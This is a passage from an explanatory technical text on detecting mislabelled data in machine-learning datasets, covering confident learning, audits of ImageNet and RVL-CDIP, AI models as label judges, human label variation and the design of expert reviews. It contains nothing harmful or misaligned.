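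Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds every error and flags nothing else. According to MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a set of lecture slides, examples of each class must carry that class's label more often than any other. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate as long as they stay on the correct side of the thresholds. For example, the model could lower page E's memo probability from 0.90 to 0.75, and the page would still count as a memo.

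The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A photograph of a leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred one is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. Northcutt and colleagues added errors of this kind to CIFAR-10 for their main tests. Errors in real datasets may follow other patterns.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

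The best-known use of the method is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in which Northcutt and two other researchers applied it to ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example to five paid online workers, along with its recorded label and the label the method suggested. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. They counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

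On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied widely between datasets. They confirmed 15 of 100 in MNIST, 2,916 of 5,440 in ImageNet, and 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. Confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3% of labels across the ten test sets.

That figure is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since the method flagged only 11% of ImageNet, these rates imply that it caught about 24% of the errors, and that the total error rate is closer to 20% than to the 6% the workers confirmed.

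Most of the missed errors were images that showed both the labelled object and another object from the list of classes. Among the unflagged images, 3.2% should clearly have had a different single label, compared with 17.7% of the flagged ones. Recall for errors with a clear replacement label is about 40%.

Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation in the 2021 audit is that larger networks learn more of the systematic label errors, and so get credit for repeating them under the original labels. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%,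 ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall.

The choice of images probably exaggerates the reversal. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag the images, and this subset includes only those for which workers accepted the label that the method derived from that network's predictions. The corrected labels therefore favored networks similar to ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

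### The full review of RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP, the standard test for document classifiers, contains 400,000 scanned pages from American tobacco litigation, each labeled as one of 16 categories, such as letter, invoice or resume. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026), Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach had people check every label, not only the suspect ones.

The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria first. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. Where two categories contained the same kind of page, they compared how often it appeared in each. For example, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned cheques to "budget". They revised the criteria whenever the annotators met a case that the criteria did not settle.

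Seven volunteer undergraduates then worked through the pages for about two years, in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. They marked each page "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether it met the criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. On a trial of 1,500 pages, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

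About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages in the dataset, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. These rates depend on the criteria, and another team might draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. The true rate under these criteria is probably a little higher, because the project lead rechecked every reported error but only some of the labels that annotators had accepted.

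### How much confident learning found

Larson and Leach could test confident learning on the 40,000 test pages because they had a verdict on every page. The review had marked 4,719 of the labels (11.8%) as wrong or unsure, and they counted both as wrong. They ran cleanlab with its default settings, using probabilities from eleven models trained on the separate training pages with their original labels.

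The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. It flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of the pages. Of the flagged pages, 39.7% to 57.1% had wrong labels, and these made up only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the wrong labels. The table shows five of the eleven models. AlexNet and VGG-16 use only the page image, BERT uses only the text, LayoutLM uses the text and the position of the words, and LayoutLMv3 uses image, text and layout.

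| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Estimated wrong | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| VGG-16 | 91.3% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, found the fewest errors. Using its probabilities, the method flagged about 880 pages, of which about 500 were mislabeled, and missed more than 4,200 other mislabeled pages. Recall did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, since LayoutLM found more errors than the less accurate AlexNet. But a developer who picked the most accurate model, as the 2021 audit did, would have had the lowest recall.

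The method missed most errors, both on pages that the review could move to another category (recall of 11.1% to 26.1%) and on the rest (10.3% to 22.3%). The results therefore do not support the explanation that the method failed because so many pages fit no category, leaving a model with no better label to propose.

### Why consistent errors stay hidden

Confident learning missed most of the wrong labels in the letter category. The criteria say that letters typically have a letterhead and often open with "Dear", while memos often have "TO", "FROM" and "SUBJECT" headings. Reviewers moved 3,878 letters to another category, and 3,253 of these (83.9%) were memos. Yet confident learning flagged only 5.6% of the letters in the test pages and found 12.3% of the errors, although 30.7% of the letter labels were wrong.

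Most memos in RVL-CDIP are labeled "memo", but the reviewers' counts imply that about 12% are labeled "letter". If those were a random 12%, a model would learn that a page with memo headings is usually a memo, and would dispute the label "letter" on the mislabeled ones. The method's proof assumes this situation.

The wrong labels were not random. Larson and Leach looked at the 1,166 test pages, across all categories, that the review had moved to a different category. LayoutLMv3 predicted the original, wrong label for 75.8% of them and the corrected label for only 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word counts repeated the wrong label on 56.8%. The pages must have contained cues to the labels the archive had used, and the stronger model learned more of them.

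Suppose the model for the ten-page archive has learned to classify memos like page E as letters, and gives page E a letter probability of 0.70 instead of 0.10. This raises the letter threshold to 0.76. Page E now reaches neither threshold, so no page labeled "letter" is counted as a memo. The estimated number of wrong letter labels drops from 1.25 to zero, even though page E is still a memo.

Models trained on RVL-CDIP could use clues other than the type of document. About 92% of the pages carry identification codes from the litigation, which reflect where a page sat in the archive. Larson and Leach found that the models used these codes mostly to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support. Near-copies may also have helped the models reproduce wrong labels, since 48.4% of the test pages that were moved to another category in the review had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the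 training set. If the copy had the same wrong label, the model had in effect already seen the answer during training, so its prediction was not truly out-of-sample.

Larson and Leach conclude that confident learning needs label errors to be both rare and unsystematic. The evidence is stronger that they need to be unsystematic. Li and colleagues tested the method on photographs with random errors and with mistakes made by people, including a version of CIFAR-10 with 40.2% of its labels wrong. Overall, it separated wrong labels from right ones about as well as their own new detector, which on that version of CIFAR-10 gave a randomly chosen wrong label a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one 94–96% of the time. Errors were much less frequent in RVL-CDIP, yet confident learning missed more than three quarters of them. The mistakes in CIFAR-10 were probably more scattered than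 those in RVL-CDIP, because its ten everyday classes have fairly clear boundaries.

Confident learning checks whether a label agrees with the way the rest of the dataset is labelled, so it can miss consistent errors however good the model's probabilities are. The archive's staff filed a certain kind of memo under "letter" every time, and only written criteria from outside the dataset make those labels wrong. A low estimate of label errors therefore means that the labels are predictable, but many could still be wrong.

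### Where the method remains useful

Even on RVL-CDIP, confident learning saved reviewers work. Its precision was between 3.4 and 4.8 times the 11.8% that they would find by picking pages at random. The advantage was greatest in categories with few errors, as these averages over the eleven models show:

| Category | Wrong labels | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
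| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% | 2.2 |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 63.5% | 14.9% | 3.0 |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% | 6.2 |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% | 4.7 |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 11 |
| Resume | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 32.0% | 26 |

To find one mislabelled resume, a reviewer would have to open about 67 random pages, but only two or three flagged pages. Recall was higher in the cleaner categories, with email as the clearest exception. When a flagged page belonged in another category, the model's prediction matched the reviewers' choice in 66.6% to 89.0% of cases.

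Reviewers with more time can find more errors by reading past the default cut-off. Larson and Leach ranked the test pages by cleanlab's label-quality score and took the worst 4,719, equal to the total number of wrong labels. Of these pages, 34.5% to 40.0% were mislabeled, which is at least 1,600 errors, compared with about 560 in a random selection of the same size. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the errors, with a precision of 38.3% to 53.3%. On this dataset, cleanlab's additional thresholds and counts mainly shortened the list, leaving out errors that the simpler rule would have caught.

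Other detectors may do better than confident learning on scattered errors. Goswami and colleagues planted errors in images, text, tables and time series, and confident learning ranked last of the four detectors they compared. On CIFAR-10 with uniformly random errors, it scored 45.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the other three scored between 73.3 and 76.7. Weak classifiers may partly explain why these results differ from those of Li and colleagues. But confident learning also scored only 42.1 on a dataset of bean measurements, even though the classifiers could tell its classes apart well.

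Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found no detector that was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged a network's probabilities over all the epochs of one training run, then took the margin between the recorded label and the most probable other label. It resembles the area under the margin and needs no cross-validation. Li and colleagues' method needs only the finished model and its training data. It examines which of the network's weights each example would change, and flags the example if that pattern fits another class better than its recorded class. On human-labelled photographs, this found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of at least 94%, even though the models had memorised almost all of them. Both methods still learn what a class looks like from the recorded labels, so they would probably miss consistent errors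 too.

A random sample is a safer way to estimate how many labels are wrong than any of these detectors. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues read 16,000 randomly chosen training pages of RVL-CDIP and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, or 9.8% including pages that fit more than one category. In the later full review, these rates were 8.97% and 10.45%. Even 400 random pages would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of the 11.8% found in the test set, whereas the closest of the eleven confident-learning estimates was almost six points too low.

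## Telling wrong labels from unclear and rare examples

How to treat a batch of hard examples depends on how many are mislabelled, ambiguous or rare. The most direct way to find out is to run a screen on data that people have already relabelled, as Guo did with 103 public classifiers and ImageNet's validation images.

### What a strict screen collects

Guo treated the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues as correct, and counted a label as wrong if the annotators had marked no object of that class, or of an equivalent class, in the image. By this rule, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of those on images that all 66 supervised classifiers (those trained on ImageNet's own labels) failed on.

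Test builders use such screens to find objects that are hard to recognise, but few of the images the screen kept showed such objects. Only 11% of the kept images had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and contained nothing that any classifier had named. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture.

The formula that links precision and recall also works with shares. If a share π of all labels is wrong, and a screen keeps a share f of all the images and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones, then the share of wrong labels among the kept images is

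θ = πc / f

Here θ is the screen's precision and c is its recall. For the 66-classifier screen, π is 0.111, f is 0.038 and θ is 0.61, which gives

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

The strictest screen therefore catches only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. It misses the rest because, for each one, at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted the same wrong label as the dataset.

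Looser screens find more of the errors, but reviewers also have to read more correct labels. The first three columns below come from Guo's results, and the last follows from the formula.

| The screen keeps an image if | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 fails it | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% |
| at least 40 of 66 classifiers fail it | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
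| at least 50 of 66 fail it | 11.5% | 42% | 43% |
| all 66 fail it | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Guo found that as screens get stricter, the share of wrong labels among the images kept rises along roughly one curve. When extra classifiers halve the number of kept images, this share grows by a factor of about 1.34, so recall falls by about a third (1.34 / 2 = 0.67). Guo fitted the curve to the supervised classifiers and used it to predict the results for two other families of classifiers on the same images, with a mean error of 2.4 percentage points for each family.

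A screen has no special ability to find wrong labels. When Guo instead ranked the images by the classifiers' average probability for the recorded label and kept the same number, 58% had wrong labels. A strict screen in effect detects label errors, but test builders often keep the examples it finds and present them as a harder test.

ImageNet-Hard tests models on images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misclassified in all 324 crops tried. About half of the images come from ImageNet's validation set. Of those images that Guo could check, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit for naming objects that were present but lost nearly as much for answers that had matched wrong labels.

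The figure of 61% depends on who did the relabelling. An earlier re-annotation of the same images, called ReaL, gives 69% for the strictest screen and 15.7% for the whole set. The two re-annotations agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but both reject only 3,008 of the 9,858 labels that at least one of them rejects.

### Where the curve fails

ImageNet-A is a test set whose makers kept photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. When Guo applied a version of their rule to validation images, the curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. The prediction was too high because the rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. This removes many confusions, so the classifier fails fewer images and the screen looks strict. But it seems to remove them about equally for right and wrong labels, so c falls as fast as f and θ hardly changes.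 With all 1,000 classes allowed, the prediction was within 4.0 points of the measured share. ImageNet-A's makers also picked out clear photographs by hand. In a sample of the published set, one volunteer judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself.

On CIFAR-10 the curve predicted too few errors. Only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human answer, but the strictest screens of one group of classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these had wrong labels. Good classifiers almost never fail on a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so the strictest screens keep few such images and wrong labels make up a large share of the rest. The curve also predicted too few errors on ImageNet-V2, 10,000 newer photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure. All 66 classifiers failed on the same 726 photographs, and 67% of these had wrong labels, while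 the curve had predicted 46%.

A maintainer therefore can't look up the mixture for a new dataset. Guo advises checking a sample of the kept images and adjusting the curve to fit.

### AI models as judges

Where no re-annotation existed, Guo checked the labels with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each was given an image, its label and a few alternative labels with dictionary definitions. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models rejected its label. The table compares the models' judgements with human ones.

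| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet validation images | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Validation images from strict screens | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-V2, mostly images that classifiers fail | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last row is based on the volunteer's verdicts, and the judges found only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer rejected. The judges' recall varies too much for them to measure how many labels are wrong in a new kind of image. On ImageNet-A they rejected 4.0% of labels. Guo tried to correct this figure using the judges' known error rates on ImageNet and got 0% to 3%, which is further from the volunteer's 10% than the uncorrected figure.

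The human verdicts were imperfect too. The volunteer marked 28% of the items as unclear and, in a check on labels with a known status, accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones. Guo also scored ReaL against the newer re-annotation on the random images and found a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56. The judges missed more errors than ReaL did but raised fewer false alarms. They are therefore useful for finding labels to check, but not for confirming that the other labels are right.

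### When people disagree

Screening examples by comparing models' answers with a single answer key also picks up ambiguous examples. Guo tested this on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Guo counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, and for 66% of the questions that six vision-language models all got wrong.

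To tell an ambiguous example from a label error, researchers collect many independent answers. CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each of about 3,000 language items. Many of these items are sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One pair received 72 votes for entailment, 25 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. Those proportions form a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of one correct answer.

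When many people label the same example, most of them should agree on another label if the recorded one is wrong, but their votes should stay divided if the example is ambiguous. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that votes on most ChaosNLI items stayed divided. That does not show how common ambiguity is, because ChaosNLI consists of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

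Votes can also mislead. Most people would accept "Saharan horned viper" for the sidewinder in ImageNet, so a near-unanimous vote would confirm a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on such fine distinctions. A careless click has the opposite effect, making a clear example look disputed.

Researchers therefore separate annotation errors from human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines annotation errors as labels assigned for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or misread instructions. Human label variation comes from real ambiguity or subjective judgement. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), researchers often overlook that both can be present in the same set of conflicting labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman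 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that splits the variation into parts, including item difficulty, annotator bias and passing noise. The paper also offers a test of whether a task has one shared truth or a different one for each annotator.

The distinction matters for language models because developers train them on people's preferences between two answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. A maintainer who changed all the disputed labels to the majority view would mostly delete real differences of opinion.

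### Asking annotators to explain themselves

Weber-Genzel and colleagues separated labelling errors from legitimate variation by asking four trained annotators to label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and explain their choices. Annotators could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

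By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels (14.7%) were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per sentence pair, so much of the disagreement persisted after the second review. In one pair, the first sentence states that the Jesuits made little effort to convert local people, and the second that their presence helped to convert them. One annotator had chosen entailment, but on rereading, all four annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation for this label.

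The rule lets annotators decide whether their own labels are errors, which is debatable. Another pair combines a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, so it counts as an error. A majority vote of the other three annotators would have kept it, since two of them accepted the explanation.

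Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various rankings put the 129 errors at the top:

| Ranking based on | Errors among the top 100 labels |
|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7% |
| Confidence from a data map | 23.7% |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 42% |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46% |
| The other annotators' judgement of the explanations | 47% |

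The data map was little better than chance, although the same kind of score had picked out faulty sentence pairs with 76% precision in the test by Swayamdipta and colleagues. The drop is probably because the small model behind this map learned from only 500 pairs and because the two tests differed. The earlier test counted both mislabelled and ambiguous pairs as successes, whereas this one counted only errors, and people had already disagreed about nearly every item. The map was much more useful alongside human votes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by the four annotators' votes and used the map only to break ties, the combined ranking was better over its whole length than any human ranking alone.

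Explanations take a lot of annotator time. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of work per sentence pair. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can write and check the explanations instead.

### Soft labels for objects in photographs

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) collected soft labels on a larger scale by re-annotating four standard datasets for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, then others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Experts who independently rated a sample mostly agreed with the votes. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, boxes that the experts called clearly correct had an average vote share of 0.74, doubtful ones 0.42 and incorrect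 ones 0.17.

The votes are themselves biased, because annotators saw a proposed class and tended to confirm it. For kitchen objects in COCO, proposing a class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced this increase to 7.2 points.

The new annotation contains 60% more objects than the original in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, and 40% more in COCO. Most of the errors were missing boxes, while only 0.1% to 2.6% of the original objects had the wrong class name. Classifier-based scores on the recorded labels cannot find missing boxes, because an object that was never annotated has no label to score.

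Many of the missing objects count as errors only under the new criteria. KITTI's makers had deliberately marked some regions as "don't care", but Penquitt and colleagues labelled the objects there. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with a vote share of at least 0.8, the number of missing boxes in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961.

They also tested label-error detectors on these real errors. Specialised methods did worse than simply listing every object that a model detects but the dataset doesn't label, starting with the most confident detections. On COCO, at the best cut-off, 38% of the listed objects were real errors, and the list contained 51% of all errors.

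### Whether models struggle where people do

Model uncertainty only partly matches human disagreement, so a difficulty score based on it may miss ambiguous examples. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the two using eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face images each labeled by emotion by up to ten people. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

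A reviewer could also look for images on which the eight models disagree, but that would find only 21.6% of the images that people disagreed on in CIFAR-10H, and 53.5% of those in FER+. On half of all CIFAR-10H images, people disagreed but the models all agreed.

This last figure overstates the gap, because one stray vote out of 51 was enough for an image to count as disputed. The average disagreement on CIFAR-10H was equivalent to about two dissenting votes out of 51, and some of those votes must be slips. The weak correlations are better evidence because they account for how much people disagreed. Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training on a single label per image, which gives a model no information about which images people disagree on.

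Object detectors show a similar gap. For objects that detectors had located correctly, Penquitt and colleagues compared the detectors' class probabilities with the soft labels from human votes. On COCO, the two distributions put between 25% and 75% of their probability on different classes, depending on the detector. More accurate detectors were no closer to the soft labels than less accurate ones.

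Language models also differ from people in that they correctly answer many of the questions people find hardest. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared students' results on four exams with those of 21 models. The rank correlation between question difficulty for students and for models was 0.13 for medical licensing questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model cannot easily stand in for a person who struggles.

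Most models failed no more than 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest. These exams had been tried out on students beforehand, so their answer keys are probably sound.

*From Model to Classroom* (2025) found better agreement between models and people about difficulty. Language models wrote Portuguese reading questions at different levels of difficulty and rated how hard they were. Experts and students gave higher average difficulty ratings to the half the models had rated harder. This was an easier test, because it compared the averages of two halves and each model rated only its own questions.

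### Separating rare from mislabelled examples

People can vote on an ambiguous example, but they often cannot tell whether an example is rare, because that depends on the rest of the dataset. Two methods use further training to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones.

**Data augmentation.** D'souza and colleagues expected extra information to help a network learn a rare example but not a wrong label. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels, 20% were rare and 60% were typical. In each epoch after the third, they selected the fifth of the images whose recorded labels the network gave the lowest probability, and showed it randomly flipped and cropped versions of them.

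The rare images then moved up the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. When the researchers altered every image, the two groups separated well at first but began to overlap late in training, probably because the network was memorising the wrong labels. Altering images also improved test accuracy. On one version of CIFAR-10, it was 60.7% with no altered images, 67.7% when all were altered and 83.1% when only the hardest were.

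D'souza and colleagues showed the separation in plots but gave no precision or recall, so a reviewer can't tell how many rare images would be flagged as suspected errors. In one of their two designs, the "rare" images were ordinary pictures that appeared once, while typical ones appeared twice. The other used images that an earlier score had ranked as least like the rest of their class, which is closer to rarity in real data. The method assumes that the network can learn something about a rare kind of image from flipped or cropped copies. That is plausible for a horse in an odd pose, but less so for an X-ray of an unusual disease.

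**Second-split forgetting.** Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divide the training set into two halves. They train a network on one half until it gets every label right, including the wrong ones, and then continue training on the other half only. For each example in the first half, they record the epoch from which the network never predicts its label again:

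forgetting time = the first epoch t* such that the prediction differs from the label at every epoch t ≥ t*

If a picture of a horse is labelled "deer", the network soon predicts "horse" for it, because the second half contains many correctly labelled horses. A correctly labelled picture of a rare kind has few or no similar pictures in the second half, so little changes its prediction and the network forgets it slowly. Maini and colleagues also describe complex examples, which belong to a common kind that is harder to learn. These have plenty of similar, correctly labelled pictures in the second half, and the network usually doesn't forget them.

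The researchers mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with simple handwritten digits and changed 10% of the labels. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as late as the mislabelled ones, but forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. In another test, they varied the size of subgroups within each class from 500 images down to 32. The network learned small groups later, but group size had little effect on how soon it forgot them. An example that the network learns late is therefore probably mislabelled if the network forgets it quickly, and more likely to be rare or complex if the network retains it.

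Forgetting time detects label errors well, but not clearly better than simpler scores. With 10% random errors in CIFAR-10, it ranked a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for average confidence during the first training, which data maps use. On a set of larger photographs, forgetting time did better, with 93.1% against 78.6% for average confidence. Its advantage was clearer when Maini and colleagues deleted examples. Removing the examples that the network learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, whereas removing those it forgot first did less harm and, with noisy labels, improved accuracy.

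Examples that a network forgets early can still have correct labels. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it soon forgot aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. Those labels were correct, but the network had been relying on the background.

The method also depends on how strongly the second training changes the network. If the learning rate is very low, the network forgets nothing, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything. In a simplified mathematical model, Maini and colleagues proved that the network forgets mislabelled examples first but eventually forgets rare ones too, so the results depend on when forgetting is measured. The proof assumes that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples, but a random half of a real dataset would contain some.

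Both methods have been tested mainly on random label errors. They would probably miss consistent errors, such as the memos labelled "letter" in RVL-CDIP. The second half of the data contains the same mistake, so the network would not be pushed to forget it, and augmentation would only train it further on the wrong label. The benchmark by Seedat and colleagues also includes more plausible errors, but each planted fault has a known cause, while a real example can be rare, unclear and mislabelled at once.

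### What people have to decide

These methods compare an example with other examples or with other people's answers. None of them determines what the label should mean. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object in a picture. The annotators found objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context after zooming in, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Under that rule, 33.3% of the images have several correct labels and 3.8% have none. A stricter or looser rule would change these figures and which labels count as errors.

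People also have to decide whether a rare example belongs in the task, because a network's training history contains no information about what the classifier is for. An aeroplane on grass clearly belongs in a set of aeroplanes, but whether a toy aeroplane does depends on the classifier's purpose.

Even when there is good reason to doubt a label, someone has to check the model's answer before replacing it. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which annotators rechecked difficult images where their labels differed from the answers of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They adopted the model's answer, or added it to their own, in about half of the cases and kept their original label in the rest. Replacing every disputed label with the model's answer would have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

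## How experts review flagged examples

A reviewer's verdict on a flagged example can depend on whether they know the written criteria, the recorded label, the model's answer and what other reviewers have said. Much of the planning for a review therefore goes into controlling what reviewers know.

### Writing criteria and choosing reviewers

Reviewers first need criteria for each class that fit its examples as well as its name. When Volkov and colleagues re-annotated ImageNet's validation images, each annotator looked through the images of a class and consulted references such as iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified wildlife photographs, before writing a working definition in a shared table. The names alone would have misled them. "Ear, spike, capitulum" nominally means the spikes of grain plants, but most of its images show corn, and "tiger cat" includes tabby cats, small wild cats called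 oncillas, and tigers. The team preferred renaming a class to discarding its images. Renaming can make a wrong label right, so this choice affects how many errors a review reports.

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team divided them into 97 related groups, with a median of seven classes per group. Where possible, the team assigned annotators subjects they already knew, such as dogs or cars. The seven annotators were not specialists in the finer distinctions, but they practised on classes chosen to be confusing and started real work only after the researchers had checked their practice results. The lead annotator also needed a basic understanding of machine learning, because renaming a class changes what a model's score means.

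Trained non-specialists can reasonably review everyday photographs, and undergraduates could review the scanned pages in RVL-CDIP once they had criteria in writing. Skin photographs need dermatologists, and coding tasks need engineers.

### Mixing in random examples

Reviewers who know that a program flagged every example in a batch may expect to find errors. Mixing in random examples, in shuffled order and without scores, removes that clue. The random examples also show how often the same reviewers reject labels when the program doesn't choose the examples.

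*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for SelfClean, a program that learns from the images alone which ones look alike. It flags an image's label if the most similar image with a different label is much closer to it than the most similar image with the same label. It also ranks images that may not belong in the dataset and pairs that may show the same object. For each kind of fault, reviewers answered a yes-or-no question about the 50 highest-ranked items and 50 random ones, without seeing the ranks. Medical experts judged two sets of skin photographs, DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, and paid online workers judged ImageNet. The table shows how often a majority of reviewers confirmed a fault.

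| Dataset | Fault | Top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | Wrong label | 22% | 32% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Wrong label | 54% | 12% |
| ImageNet | Wrong label | 36% | 0% |
| DDI | Does not belong | 12% | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Does not belong | 14% | 4% |
| ImageNet | Does not belong | 62% | 48% |

On DDI, the experts rejected 22% of the labels on images chosen by the ranking but an even larger share of the labels on the random images, so there is no evidence that the ranking helped on that dataset. On Fitzpatrick17k, the ranking found errors 4.5 times as often as random selection.

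The workers' answers about random images also show problems with the questions. The online workers judged that 48% of random ImageNet images did not belong, whereas Volkov and colleagues found that only 3.8% of the validation images contained no object from the 1,000 classes. The instructions asked whether an image was "not a valid input for the task at hand", which workers can't answer if they don't know the task. The same workers found no wrong labels among 50 random images. If 12% of labels were wrong, as in the validation set, a sample of 50 should include about six wrong labels, and the chance of it including none would be less than 0.2%. The workers probably accepted any label that looked plausible.

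### Hiding the model's answer

In the study by Penquitt and colleagues, the votes on proposed classes showed that a suggested answer can influence a reviewer. The recorded label may have the same effect, so in a strict design the reviewer names what the example shows before seeing either the label or the model's prediction.

That is difficult with 1,000 possible names, and Volkov and colleagues instead gave their annotators a lot of help. The images came class by class, so annotators could tell what the recorded label was. Next to each image they saw up to five suggested boxes and a model's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures of each class. This helped them notice objects they might otherwise have missed. The predictions were anonymous and optional, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced the annotators, and don't estimate how often.

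A reviewing tool can also explain why the model disagrees. In the system of Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, a program computes a margin for each new example:

margin = P(label the model predicts) − P(recorded label)

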